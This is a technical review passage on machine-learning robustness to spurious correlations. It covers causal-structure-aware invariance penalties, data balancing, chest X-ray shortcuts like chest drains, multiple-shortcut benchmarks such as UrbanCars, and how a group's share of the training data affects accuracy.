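Veitch and colleagues explain why no single penalty suits every dataset. They start from a test people often run by hand, changing only the attribute of an input and checking whether the prediction changes. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been with the attribute Z set to z and everything else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

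Training data rarely contain both versions of an input, so a penalty usually cannot enforce invariance directly. But invariance has consequences that can be observed in ordinary data, and these depend on how the label Y came about. In an anti-causal task, the label causes the features. For example, a reviewer forms an opinion of a film and then writes a text that expresses it. In a causal task, the features cause the label, as when shoppers read a review and vote on whether it was helpful.

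| Task | Source of the association between Y and Z | An invariant predictor satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding or selection | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
| Causal | Confounding | f(X) independent of Z |
| Causal | Selection | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

The last row also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that the attribute adds no information about the label once we know the part of the input it doesn't influence and have accounted for the non-causal link.

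The proof is short. An invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that the attribute does not influence, written $X_Z^\perp$, so the question is when that part is independent of Z. In the anti-causal case, the only open path between them runs through the label:

$$Z \;\text{- - -}\; Y \rightarrow X_Z^\perp$$

Once Y is fixed, Z carries no further information about $X_Z^\perp$. In the causal case with a common cause U, the path is

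$$X_Z^\perp \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z$$

Here $X_Z^\perp$ and Z are independent, but fixing Y makes them dependent because both help explain Y. Under selection, the dataset contains only examples that passed a filter on Y and Z. The filter makes $X_Z^\perp$ and Z dependent through Y, and fixing Y removes that dependence.

An invented set of 400 reviews illustrates the causal case with confounding. All the book reviews are positive, all the others are negative, and book buyers vote "helpful" more readily than other buyers. The core feature is whether a review is detailed.

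| Reviews | Helpful | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed and positive | 90 | 10 |
| Brief and positive | 50 | 50 |
| Detailed and negative | 50 | 50 |
| Brief and negative | 10 | 90 |

Half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are detailed. Among the helpful reviews, however, 64 per cent of the positive ones and 83 per cent of the negative ones are detailed. A predictor that uses only detail is therefore independent of sentiment overall, but not conditional on the label. A penalty that enforces independence conditional on the label would push the model away from detail, the right feature.

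The two conditions conflict whenever the attribute is correlated with the label. If a yes-or-no prediction is independent of a binary Z given Y, then

$$P(f{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(f{=}1 \mid Z{=}0) = \big[P(f{=}1 \mid Y{=}1) - P(f{=}1 \mid Y{=}0)\big]\big[P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)\big]$$

The prediction can also be independent of Z overall only if one of the brackets on the right is zero. Either the attribute is unrelated to the label, in which case there was no correlation to correct, or the prediction is unrelated to the label and useless. Fairness researchers call these two conditions demographic parity (independence) and equalised odds (independence given the label).

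### The text experiments

Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into an MMD penalty. The marginal penalty compares the model's predictions between attribute values over all the data, and the conditional penalty does this within each class and sums the results. They fine-tuned BERT with one penalty or the other at various strengths.

Their first experiment, an anti-causal task, was to predict the star rating of Amazon clothing reviews. The attribute was a meaningless suffix added to common words such as "the", and the researchers could swap the suffix to produce exact counterfactual pairs. With the conditional penalty, swapping the suffix changed as few as 1.4 per cent of predictions. The lowest figure for the marginal penalty was 2.8 per cent, and strong marginal penalties also reduced accuracy.

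They then used real sentiment as the attribute, with the star rating as a proxy, and built two tasks from the same collection of reviews. The anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had the tag "Clothing", and the causal task was to predict whether readers found the review helpful. Sentiment and label agreed 30 per cent of the time in training. When agreement rose to 80 per cent in the test data, an unpenalised model did worse than chance on the causal task. In each task, the penalty that matched the causal structure gave the most robust accuracy. When the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa, the anti-causal model was more sensitive to the change with the marginal penalty than with no penalty.

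MultiNLI is anti-causal because its annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. As the theory predicts, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve on the baseline. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every sentence pair the same label, so worst-group accuracy was zero.

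These experiments support the theory where the causal structure is known. For the causal task, the researchers created the confounding themselves by requiring a different number of votes for "helpful" depending on sentiment. Someone with a new dataset has to work out the structure before applying the theory.

A more recent penalty follows the same within-class logic. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) averages a network's features for each group. The difference between two groups with the same label but different attributes gives a spurious direction, and the difference between two groups with the same attribute but different labels gives a core direction. The method starts with a worst-group loss and adds a penalty for relying on the spurious direction and a reward for relying on the core direction. Worst-group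 accuracy was 91.2 per cent on Waterbirds and 91.4 per cent on CelebA, though an earlier method also reached 91.4 per cent on CelebA. A constraint on averages is much weaker than independence, so features could satisfy it and still reveal the attribute in other ways.

### Independence does not guarantee invariance

Even the correct penalty enforces only a necessary condition for invariance. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this, since independence across a whole distribution does not guarantee invariance for each individual input. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a non-constant yes-or-no predictor would give the same answer after the attribute changes.

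For example, suppose a model predicts "helpful" only for positive reviews with an even number of words and negative reviews with an odd number. If even and odd lengths are equally common among both positive and negative reviews, the predictions are independent of sentiment. But changing a review's sentiment without changing its length always reverses the prediction.

A trained network is unlikely to learn such a rule, and in Veitch and colleagues' experiments the matching penalty reduced sensitivity to the attribute. But the proof shows that a low penalty is not itself evidence of invariance, so a model still needs to be tested on altered inputs where possible. Fawkes and Evans also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that the attribute does not affect. If the attribute affects every variable, the only invariant predictors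 are constants.

### Balancing under four causal structures

Causal structure also determines when balancing works. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study joint balancing, which makes label and attribute independent by turning the training distribution P into

$$Q(X,Y,Z) = P(X,Y,Z)\,\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)}$$

On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land would get a weight of 14.7 and each landbird on land a weight of 0.78. Waterbirds would still make up 23 per cent of the data, but they would also make up 23 per cent of each background. The group balancing described earlier, which makes all four groups the same size, also removes the correlation.

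They tested joint balancing on four tasks. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent, first on data like its own training data and then on data where label and attribute are unrelated. Worst-group accuracy is measured on the second kind of data.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy on training distribution | Accuracy without the correlation | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, anti-causal | Correlated | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
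| Digits, anti-causal | Jointly balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Reviews, causal | Class-balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 |
| Reviews, causal | Jointly balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |
| Digits, second attribute | Jointly balanced | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Digits, entangled | Jointly balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |

In the simple digit task, the model had to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and the top of each image contained red or blue noise correlated with the label. Joint balancing worked because the digit's shape is independent of the noise colour within each class. Once colour and label are independent too, colour adds no information about the label beyond what the shape provides. The researchers could no longer recover the colour from the balanced network's features with better than chance accuracy.

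The review task was to predict helpfulness, with suffixes on common words as the attribute. Joint balancing improved worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points, but it stayed below 50 per cent. The fall in training-distribution accuracy from 65.8 to 57.4 per cent overstates the harm, since each model was tested on its own mix and the class-balanced model could use the suffixes. Without the correlation, the jointly balanced model was slightly better.

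Balancing is nevertheless the wrong correction for a causal task, as the 400 invented reviews show. Suppose that we weight them so that each combination of sentiment and helpfulness counts equally. Before balancing, 50 per cent of both positive and negative reviews were detailed. Afterwards, the figures are 40 and 60 per cent, so balancing has created a correlation between the core feature and the attribute. Sentiment also remains useful to the model. Among detailed reviews, 79 per cent of the positive ones and 70 per cent of the negative ones are now helpful, compared with 90 and 50 per cent before. Schrouff and colleagues express the first effect as

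$$Q(X_Z^\perp \mid Z) = \sum_Y P(X_Z^\perp \mid Z, Y)\,P(Y)$$

The right side depends on Z, because fixing the label makes $X_Z^\perp$ and Z dependent in a causal task.

In the third task, a green cross on the left or right of the image was also correlated with the label. Balancing on the noise colour left the cross as a usable shortcut.

The complete failure on the entangled task had a different cause. The noise was blue if the digit was high or Z was 1, and red otherwise. In training, red noise therefore always meant a low digit, even after Y and Z were balanced. In the test images, the colour depended on Z alone, so high digits appeared with red noise for the first time. The worst-group accuracy of zero suggests that the model classified all the red-noise high digits as low. This test goes beyond strict subpopulation shift because the images within a group changed as well as the group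 proportions. It shows that balancing a recorded attribute does not necessarily balance the visible features of the images.

Schrouff and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for balancing to work. The first is that the core features are independent of the attribute given the label. The second is that, in the balanced data, the core features contain all the input's information about the label. The first generally fails in causal tasks, and the second fails in the entangled task and when there is a second correlated attribute.

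### Combining balancing with a penalty

Balancing and penalties both aim to remove the influence of the attribute, so it is natural to combine them. Adding the conditional penalty to balanced data made little difference in the simple digit task, but helped considerably at moderate strengths in the entangled task. In the entangled task, colour still varies with Z among low digits, so if a model relies on colour, its predictions depend on Z within that class, and the penalty discourages this.

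When the data included a second attribute, a cross correlated with both the label and the noise colour, the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance level. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the penalised model relied on the cross alone.

The causal review task is the clearest example of how balancing can interfere with the marginal penalty. On the original data, the penalty is appropriate because the core features are independent of the attribute. With a medium or strong penalty, accuracy was nearly the same however strong the correlation was in the test data. Balancing makes the core features depend on the attribute, so the same penalty removes useful information. On balanced data, medium strengths made accuracy vary more across test sets, and models were less accurate than those trained on the original data at similar strengths. For such a task, the paper recommends using the penalty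 without balancing the data first.

### When nobody knows the causal graph

Practitioners rarely know the full causal graph of their data, but to choose between the two penalties, they mainly need to know whether the label came before or after the features and whether the association arose from confounding or selection. They can sometimes tell from how the data were collected, for example from the instructions given to MultiNLI's annotators.

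Even the direction of causation can be disputed. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students about handwritten digits. One reports the view that the task is anti-causal, because the writer had a digit in mind before drawing it. The other replies that most image classification is causal, because people choose the labels by looking at the pixels. The causal structure is clearer when a tumour biopsy is paired with an X-ray, since the tumour causes both the test result and the shadow on the image.

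For many image datasets, the choice of penalty does not depend on resolving this dispute. If the core features determine the label almost perfectly and the label is correlated with the attribute, the core features must be correlated with the attribute too. A penalty that makes predictions independent of the attribute therefore forces errors, as in the Waterbirds calculation above. The conditional penalty at least allows a perfect classifier, because its predictions are always independent of the attribute given the label. The causal direction matters more when the label is noisy, as with votes on reviews. Veitch and colleagues also note that their marginal condition assumes no other link between the core features and the attribute, and that if such a link exists, a penalty based on this condition discards too much information.

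Schrouff and colleagues suggest inferring the data's causal structure from how well different corrections perform. They tried this on CelebA with a VGG image network and 4,096 group-balanced training images, assuming the task was anti-causal.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on the original data | 79.1% | 31.4% |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% |
| Balanced data, pretrained network | 87.4% | 72.6% |
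| Conditional penalty on the original data | 81.3% | 14.6% |

Pretraining improved accuracy but barely reduced the dependence of predictions on gender, so the researchers doubt that poor features were the main problem. Worst-group accuracy with the penalty was low, as it was in the digit task with a second attribute, and they conclude that another confounder is probably at work. However, they found no other attribute with a major correlation in the balanced data, and suggest that several small effects may add up or that the dataset may not record the relevant attribute.

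The evidence for that diagnosis is weak. The test set had 400 images, or about 100 per group, so a worst-group accuracy near 67 per cent has a standard error of almost five points. The penalised models varied even more, with a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.6 per cent on the worst group by subsampling CelebA to groups of equal size, so part of the remaining gap may come from the network and its tuning rather than from the causal structure. When a causal argument does not settle which method to use, researchers can compare balancing and the two penalties directly on a group-labelled validation set with enough examples of every group.

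## Correcting for the wrong attribute, or for only one of several

Classifiers for chest X-rays often work better for one sex than the other, and the obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of men and women. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* by training networks on images of men only, of women only, and of both in equal numbers. One task was to detect pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung and can make it collapse. On the NIH images, the networks did better on men whichever training set they used, even the one with only women, while on CheXpert they did better on women.

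Some researchers had suspected that breast tissue, which can leave the lungs underexposed, caused the gap. But cropping the lower two fifths from every image did not close it, and a difference in anatomy should not favour men in one dataset and women in the other. Weng and colleagues concluded that some unknown property of the datasets was responsible.

### Chest drains and the gap between the sexes

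Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, looked for that property by clustering images according to the network's features and comparing the clusters with the largest and smallest errors. This led them to chest drains, the tubes used to treat a pneumothorax. The networks predicted a pneumothorax with more confidence when a drain was visible, in both datasets and for both sexes, whether or not the patient had the condition. A patient with a drain has usually been diagnosed already, so the shortcut helps least with undiagnosed patients, who most need a diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

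Drains are unevenly spread between the sexes, and the pattern differs between the datasets. Among NIH patients with a pneumothorax, 49.5 per cent of the men and 42.8 per cent of the women had a drain, so relying on drains detects a larger share of the sick men than of the sick women. In CheXpert, about half of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain in both sexes. But 23.0 per cent of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7 per cent of the women, so the shortcut causes more false positives among men. This would explain why the gap changed direction. A classifier that used only drains would have an AUC on CheXpert of (1 + 0.505 − 0.230)/2 = 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women.

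Olesen and colleagues used CheXpert to test whether chest drains explain the gap between the sexes in pneumothorax detection. With the natural mix of drains in the test images, the gap was significant (p < 0.001). When they made drains equally common in men and women, the gap was no longer significant (p > 0.1). Training on equal numbers of men and women could not have achieved this, because it leaves the link between drains and pneumothorax as strong as before. The explanation is still in doubt because other illnesses also differed between the best and worst clusters, and some of the drain labels came from non-experts.

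For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the same procedure pointed to ECG wires. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95 per cent of the labelled images from the worst cluster and 10 per cent of those from the best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50 and 99 per cent. This evidence is weaker because the researchers labelled the images themselves, only 100 per cluster, and did not check whether balancing the wires closes the gap between the sexes.

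Later work corrects for the drain directly. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on CheXpert images in which most patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and most others did not. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern and 0.23 on those that went against it. They adjusted the scores separately for images with and without drains, to what they would be if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. For example, if 75 per cent of patients with drains and 25 per cent of the others have a pneumothorax, a score of 0.75 in the first group and 0.25 in the second both become 0.5. After the adjustment, the AUC was 0.73 on both kinds of test image. The method requires knowing whether each new image shows a drain, and the test sets had only 100 images.

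Recorded attributes such as sex and race may also miss the largest gaps in accuracy. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy for Black patients, the recorded group with the largest disparity, was 3 points below average. In one group found by clustering, accuracy differed from the average by 26 points. Searching many clusters will turn up more extreme gaps than checking a few groups fixed in advance, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference.

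### Grouping by the attribute that shows the gap

Nobody controlled how drains, sex and disease were mixed in the X-ray datasets. In a 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Alloula and colleagues built a similar situation and set the proportions themselves. Each example has a label Y, a shortcut A and a bystander attribute S.

| Data | Label Y | Shortcut A | Bystander S |
|---|---|---|---|
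| Handwritten digits | Odd or even | Black or white background | Red or green digit |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling |
| CivilComments | Toxic | Mentions gender | Mentions religion |

In the training data, A agrees with Y in 95 per cent of examples with one value of S and 80 per cent of examples with the other. In the test data, all eight combinations of Y, S and A are equally common.

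The model looks unfair with respect to S, even though S is not a shortcut. A classifier that used only A would be right on 95 per cent of one S group and 80 per cent of the other, a gap of 15 points, but its accuracy would be 87.5 per cent for both values of A. The ERM models showed a similar pattern on CheXpert validation images with the training mix, where accuracy differed by 11.6 points between the sexes and by 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker. On the test images, the gap was 5.2 points for sex and 22.0 points for pacemakers. An audit on data like the training data would therefore have pointed to sex, although the pacemaker was the cause.

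Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models with four methods and many ways of forming groups. The methods were group DRO, resampling, training a separate classifier for each group on shared features, and making features from different groups harder to tell apart. Grouping by A and Y together (or by A alone for the last two methods) generally gave the best results, and raised AUC on the test data by more than 0.07 in some experiments. Grouping by S lowered AUC in 10 of 16 experiments, by as much as 0.14 in one. They report no effect in four others and do not account for the remaining two.

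Grouping by S did not even help the S groups. The table gives results for group DRO and resampling, averaged over the four datasets.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the weaker S group | Gap between S groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| S | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| S and Y | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| A and Y | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Y, S and A | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

### Calculating what a grouping can correct

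Alloula and colleagues explain these results by how close each grouping can bring the training mix to the balanced test mix. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. If $p_c$ is the share of combination c in the training data, and each combination makes up one eighth of the test data, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_{c=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \ln \frac{1/8}{p_c}$$

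Suppose that both labels are equally common in each S group. The eight combinations then have four different shares, each of which occurs twice.

| Combination | Share before balancing | After balancing A and Y |
|---|---|---|
| First S group, A agrees with Y | 23.75% | 13.6% |
| Second S group, A agrees with Y | 20% | 11.4% |
| First S group, A disagrees with Y | 1.25% | 5% |
| Second S group, A disagrees with Y | 5% | 20% |

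Before any correction, D is 0.527. Balancing S, Y, or S and Y together doesn't change it, because those groups are already the same size. Balancing the four groups formed by A and Y lowers D to 0.113. It doesn't reach zero because four fifths of the bias-conflicting examples come from the second S group. Balancing all eight combinations of A, S and Y brings D to zero.

These are the published values. The paper prints the divergence in the opposite order, from the training mix to the balanced one, but that order would give 0.344 before correction instead of 0.527.

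Across groupings, the smallest divergence a method could reach correlated strongly with test performance, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all the groupings have a divergence close to 0, 0.113 or 0.527, and the correlation mostly reflects the difference between groupings that include both A and Y and those that don't.

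The calculation does account for two further results. Randomly splitting the A and Y groups into smaller ones made little difference to performance, and it leaves the divergence unchanged. Mislabelling up to 10 per cent of the group labels also did little harm. Performance fell beyond that point, but group DRO and resampling still beat ERM.

Completely random groups usually gave worse results than ERM. Alloula and colleagues therefore advise against using these methods when nobody knows whether the recorded attributes are related to the bias. This advice is hard to apply, because a user who can calculate the divergence already knows the shortcut and has labels for it. The experiments also cover only spurious correlations, in data sampled to exact proportions. If a group does badly because it has few examples or poor labels, grouping by that attribute may be the right choice.

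### Two shortcuts at once

Even when a correction targets the right attribute, that attribute may be only one of several that a model can use as shortcuts. In Schrouff and colleagues' digit images, balancing one attribute left a second one usable as a shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, show that correcting for only one attribute can leave some groups worse off than no correction.

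Each image in their dataset, UrbanCars, shows a car pasted onto a background next to another object. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the car in 95 per cent of images, and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) also matches it in 95 per cent. Within each class, whether the background matches is independent of whether the object does. *GRIT* (2025) lists 3,610 images per class in which both match, 190 in which only the background doesn't match, 190 in which only the object doesn't, and 10 in which neither matches.

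Li and colleagues gave some methods labels for both shortcuts and gave others labels for only one. They report results as gaps from an average accuracy weighted by the training mix. The table converts these gaps into accuracies, in per cent.

| Shortcut labels | Method | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in training | ERM | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Background | Group DRO | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
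| Background | Subsampling | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Object | Subsampling | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Both | Group DRO | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Both | Subsampling | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

Correcting the models for one shortcut, background or object, made them much less accurate on images where the other was wrong. The same happened with last-layer retraining and with a method that trains separate classifiers for each group. *ExMap* (2024) also finds that retraining the last layer with only background labels makes the model less accurate on images with the wrong object than a model trained with ERM. This problem doesn't show up in worst-group accuracy, which rose in all eight of Li and colleagues' combinations of a method and a single labelled shortcut, because the worst group consists of images with both shortcuts wrong.

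Labels for both shortcuts help, but they divide the data into eight groups. Subsampling then keeps 10 images from each group, or 80 of the 8,000, compared with 800 when it uses background labels alone. Having so few images probably explains its low accuracy everywhere.

Methods that infer groups from early mistakes correct for whichever shortcut the first network is using when those mistakes are collected. After one epoch of ERM, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6 per cent of validation images and the object in 60.6 per cent. After two epochs, both figures were about 71 per cent. When Just Train Twice collected the network's errors after one epoch, the gap for wrong backgrounds shrank from 15.3 to 8.1 points and the gap for wrong objects grew from 11.2 to 13.3. When it collected them after two epochs, the gap was 23.3 points for wrong backgrounds and 5.3 for wrong objects.

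Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. Their evidence that suppressing one shortcut strengthens another is weaker here. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points before the last layer was refitted on images with altered textures and by 36 points afterwards, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images.

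### Why some groups lose

Li and colleagues describe the effect as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that a group can lose accuracy even if that reliance stays the same. In his model, the core feature and the shortcuts are independent within each class, and logistic regression adds up their evidence. A feature that matches the label with probability p adds ln(p/(1 − p)) when it is right and subtracts the same amount when it is wrong.

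In UrbanCars, each shortcut has p = 0.95, which gives it a log-odds weight of 2.94. Suppose the car itself indicates the class with p = 0.9, which gives it a weight of 2.20. The table gives the score for the right class when the car is clear.

| Image | Both shortcuts in use | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Only background wrong | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Only object wrong | 2.20 | −0.75 |
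| Both wrong | −3.69 | −0.75 |

When only the object points to the wrong class, the background at first cancels its effect, so the car determines the prediction. Removing the background removes this offset, and the model misclassifies the image even though the object's weight has not changed. The lowest score in the table still rises. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy for individual groups.

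The model classifies every group correctly once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. At p = 0.99, the core feature (the car) would count for 4.60, which is less than the two shortcuts combined (5.89) but more than either alone, so correcting for one shortcut would be enough.

The UrbanCars results partly fit this account. If the background no longer has any influence, accuracy should be the same whether only the object is mismatched with the class or the background is too. With background labels, subsampling had nearly equal accuracy in the two cases (56.2 and 56.8 per cent), but group DRO's accuracy fell from 69.1 to 39.5 per cent, which suggests that its models still used the background to some extent.

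Alavi tested the theory by editing images so that a shortcut no longer predicts the label. On a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 66.5 per cent. Randomising the background raised this to 93.4 per cent, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was wrong fell from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent. Randomising both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 per cent. The losses were much larger with eight artificial shortcuts in small photographs of cats and dogs. After Alavi randomised four of them, accuracy on images in which only some of the other four were wrong fell by an average of 42 points.

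### Methods for several shortcuts

Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each shortcut, using images with that shortcut altered. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy was 90.8 per cent when both shortcuts were misleading and higher when only one was. The user doesn't need to label individual images but has to know what the shortcuts are and how to alter them. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) instead infers visual concepts from the images, and reports a worst-group accuracy of 80.0 per cent.

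Alavi's method, PEEL, tests candidate edits and keeps those that change the model's scores more than irrelevant edits do. With exact edits for both shortcuts, its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 94.1 per cent, against 80.5 for group DRO. This accuracy fell to 72.0 per cent when a generative model produced the edits, mainly because many of them did not change the shortcut.

Edits can also damage the object that determines the label. In the Waterbirds experiment that randomised only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent when the bird was replaced with one of the other class in 5 per cent of the edited images. PEEL therefore includes a check of a random sample from each type of edit.

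Comparisons between papers are unreliable on this dataset too. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer with labels for both shortcuts and got 44.5 per cent accuracy on images where both shortcuts were wrong, while Alavi reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.9 per cent for the same method. Much of the difference could come from the data used for retraining, since both shortcuts are wrong in only 20 training images.

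Most standard benchmarks still treat one attribute as the shortcut, as do recent methods such as the one in *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025). This assumption is doubtful even for CelebA, where *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examines seven attributes, including gender, heavy makeup, lipstick and youth, and finds unequal accuracy across the groups they form with blond hair. Several of these attributes are closely related to gender, so balancing gender may partly correct for them. Testing this requires measuring accuracy for groups formed from several attributes at once, and some of those groups contain very few images.

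## When the share of a group in the training data matters

Balancing is based on the idea that a model becomes more accurate on a group when that group makes up more of the training data. Weng and colleagues' chest X-ray networks are a counterexample, because on the NIH images even the networks trained only on women performed better on men. Collecting more data from a group costs money, so it helps to know in advance whether the group's share will affect accuracy.

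Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, treat the make-up of a dataset as something to choose, like any other part of training. They model the loss of group g as

$$\text{loss}_g = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{\,p_g}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{\,q_g}} + \delta_g$$

Here $n$ is the total number of training examples and $n_g$ is the number from group $g$. The first term falls as $n_g$ grows, the second falls as $n$ grows, and $\delta_g$ is the loss that remains however much data is added. If $n$ is fixed, only the first term depends on the group's share.

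Suppose two groups make up 90 and 10 per cent of future cases, and both have the same σ and p = 1. The average loss is then lowest when the smaller group supplies 25 per cent of the training data. Giving a small group more than its natural share can therefore improve average performance too, which is one of the main points of Rolf and colleagues. To minimize the worst group's loss when one group's σ² is four times the other's, the best split is 80/20 rather than equal, with the larger share going to the group with the larger σ².

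### Eleven shares for each group

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, measured how accuracy changes with a group's share of the training data. They trained a network on a random part of a dataset, then fine-tuned it on 11 sets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They repeated this nine times for each attribute. Three of the researchers also worked on the pacemaker experiments described earlier.

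The tasks were to tell odd from even digits, find fluid around the lungs in X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, recognise malignant skin lesions in HAM10000, and detect toxic comments in CivilComments. The researchers tried the scaling formula above, but its parameter estimates were too unstable to use. For one sex in MIMIC-CXR, the estimate of τ was 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746. They instead fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy and averaged the two slopes.

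In the paper's 2026 revision, the slopes range from about 0 to 0.14, so a group can gain up to 14 percentage points when its share of the training data rises from 0 to 100%. The table gives examples from the first version, for fully fine-tuned networks. The last column gives the difference between the two groups' rates of positive examples, such as malignant lesions.

| Dataset | Attribute | Gain from 0 to 100% share (points) | Difference in positive rate (points) |
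|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Source of the image | 12.9 | 10 |
| HAM10000 | Location of the lesion | 8.2 | 1 |
| HAM10000 | Random groups | −1.0 | 1 |
| CivilComments | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 15 |
| CivilComments | Mention of gender | 2.3 | 5 |
| CivilComments | Random groups | 0.8 | 0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Frontal or lateral view | 3.4 | 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 24 |
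| MIMIC-CXR | Age | 0.9 | 12 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 0.4 | 5 |

The random groups show that chance alone can produce a slope of about one point on HAM10000 and CivilComments. When the researchers refitted only the last layer, the effects were much smaller, at most 2.0 points.

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for these differences, and none consistently predicted the slopes, although some individual correlations were significant. The explanations were that a group might benefit more from a larger share if it was rare in the first round of training, if the network did badly on it at the start, or if its classes were very unequal. A larger share did not help some groups that made up less than 20 per cent of the original data, or some of the groups with the lowest initial performance.

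### The latent separation hypothesis

Their own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, is that a group's share matters more the further apart the groups lie in the features that a network computes before its last layer. If men and women with the same diagnosis produce much the same features, a last layer fitted to men should also work for women. But a last layer fitted to one X-ray view may fail on another if the two views, such as frontal and lateral, produce very different features.

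The measure of separation is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The comparison is within each class, so a difference in disease rates does not count as separation.

Suppose this distance is at most ε in both classes of the test data. A last layer divides the possible features into a region where it predicts "sick" and a region where it predicts "healthy". The probability that a sick woman's features fall in the "sick" region can differ by at most ε from the same probability for all sick patients. Her group's balanced accuracy is therefore within ε of the overall balanced accuracy. This holds for any last layer, so for two layers fitted to data with different shares,

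$$|\text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

where $\text{Acc}_a$ is the balanced accuracy on group a and the primes mark the two layers. If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by 0.2 points, no group's accuracy can change by more than 6.2 points. When the two groups are equally common within each class of the test data, each lies within ε/2 of the class as a whole, and 2ε in the bound shrinks to ε.

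The theorem requires the features to stay fixed, so it covers refitting the last layer but not full fine-tuning. The first version also assumed that changing the groups' shares left the class proportions unchanged, which was true of only 10 of the 25 groupings in the experiments. The revised proof doesn't use that assumption, because balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight. The bound guarantees that shares matter little when separation is small, but it doesn't establish whether they matter when separation is large.

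The researchers estimate the distance separately along each dimension of the features, using histograms with 50 bins, and average the results. This can miss differences that appear only in how dimensions vary together, so the calculated bound is not guaranteed to hold. With few examples, the estimated distance can instead be too large. The HAM10000 test set has 175 malignant lesions, which is an average of fewer than two per bin for each group if the groups are equal in size, and the estimated distance was more than 0.25 even between random groups.

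### How good the evidence is

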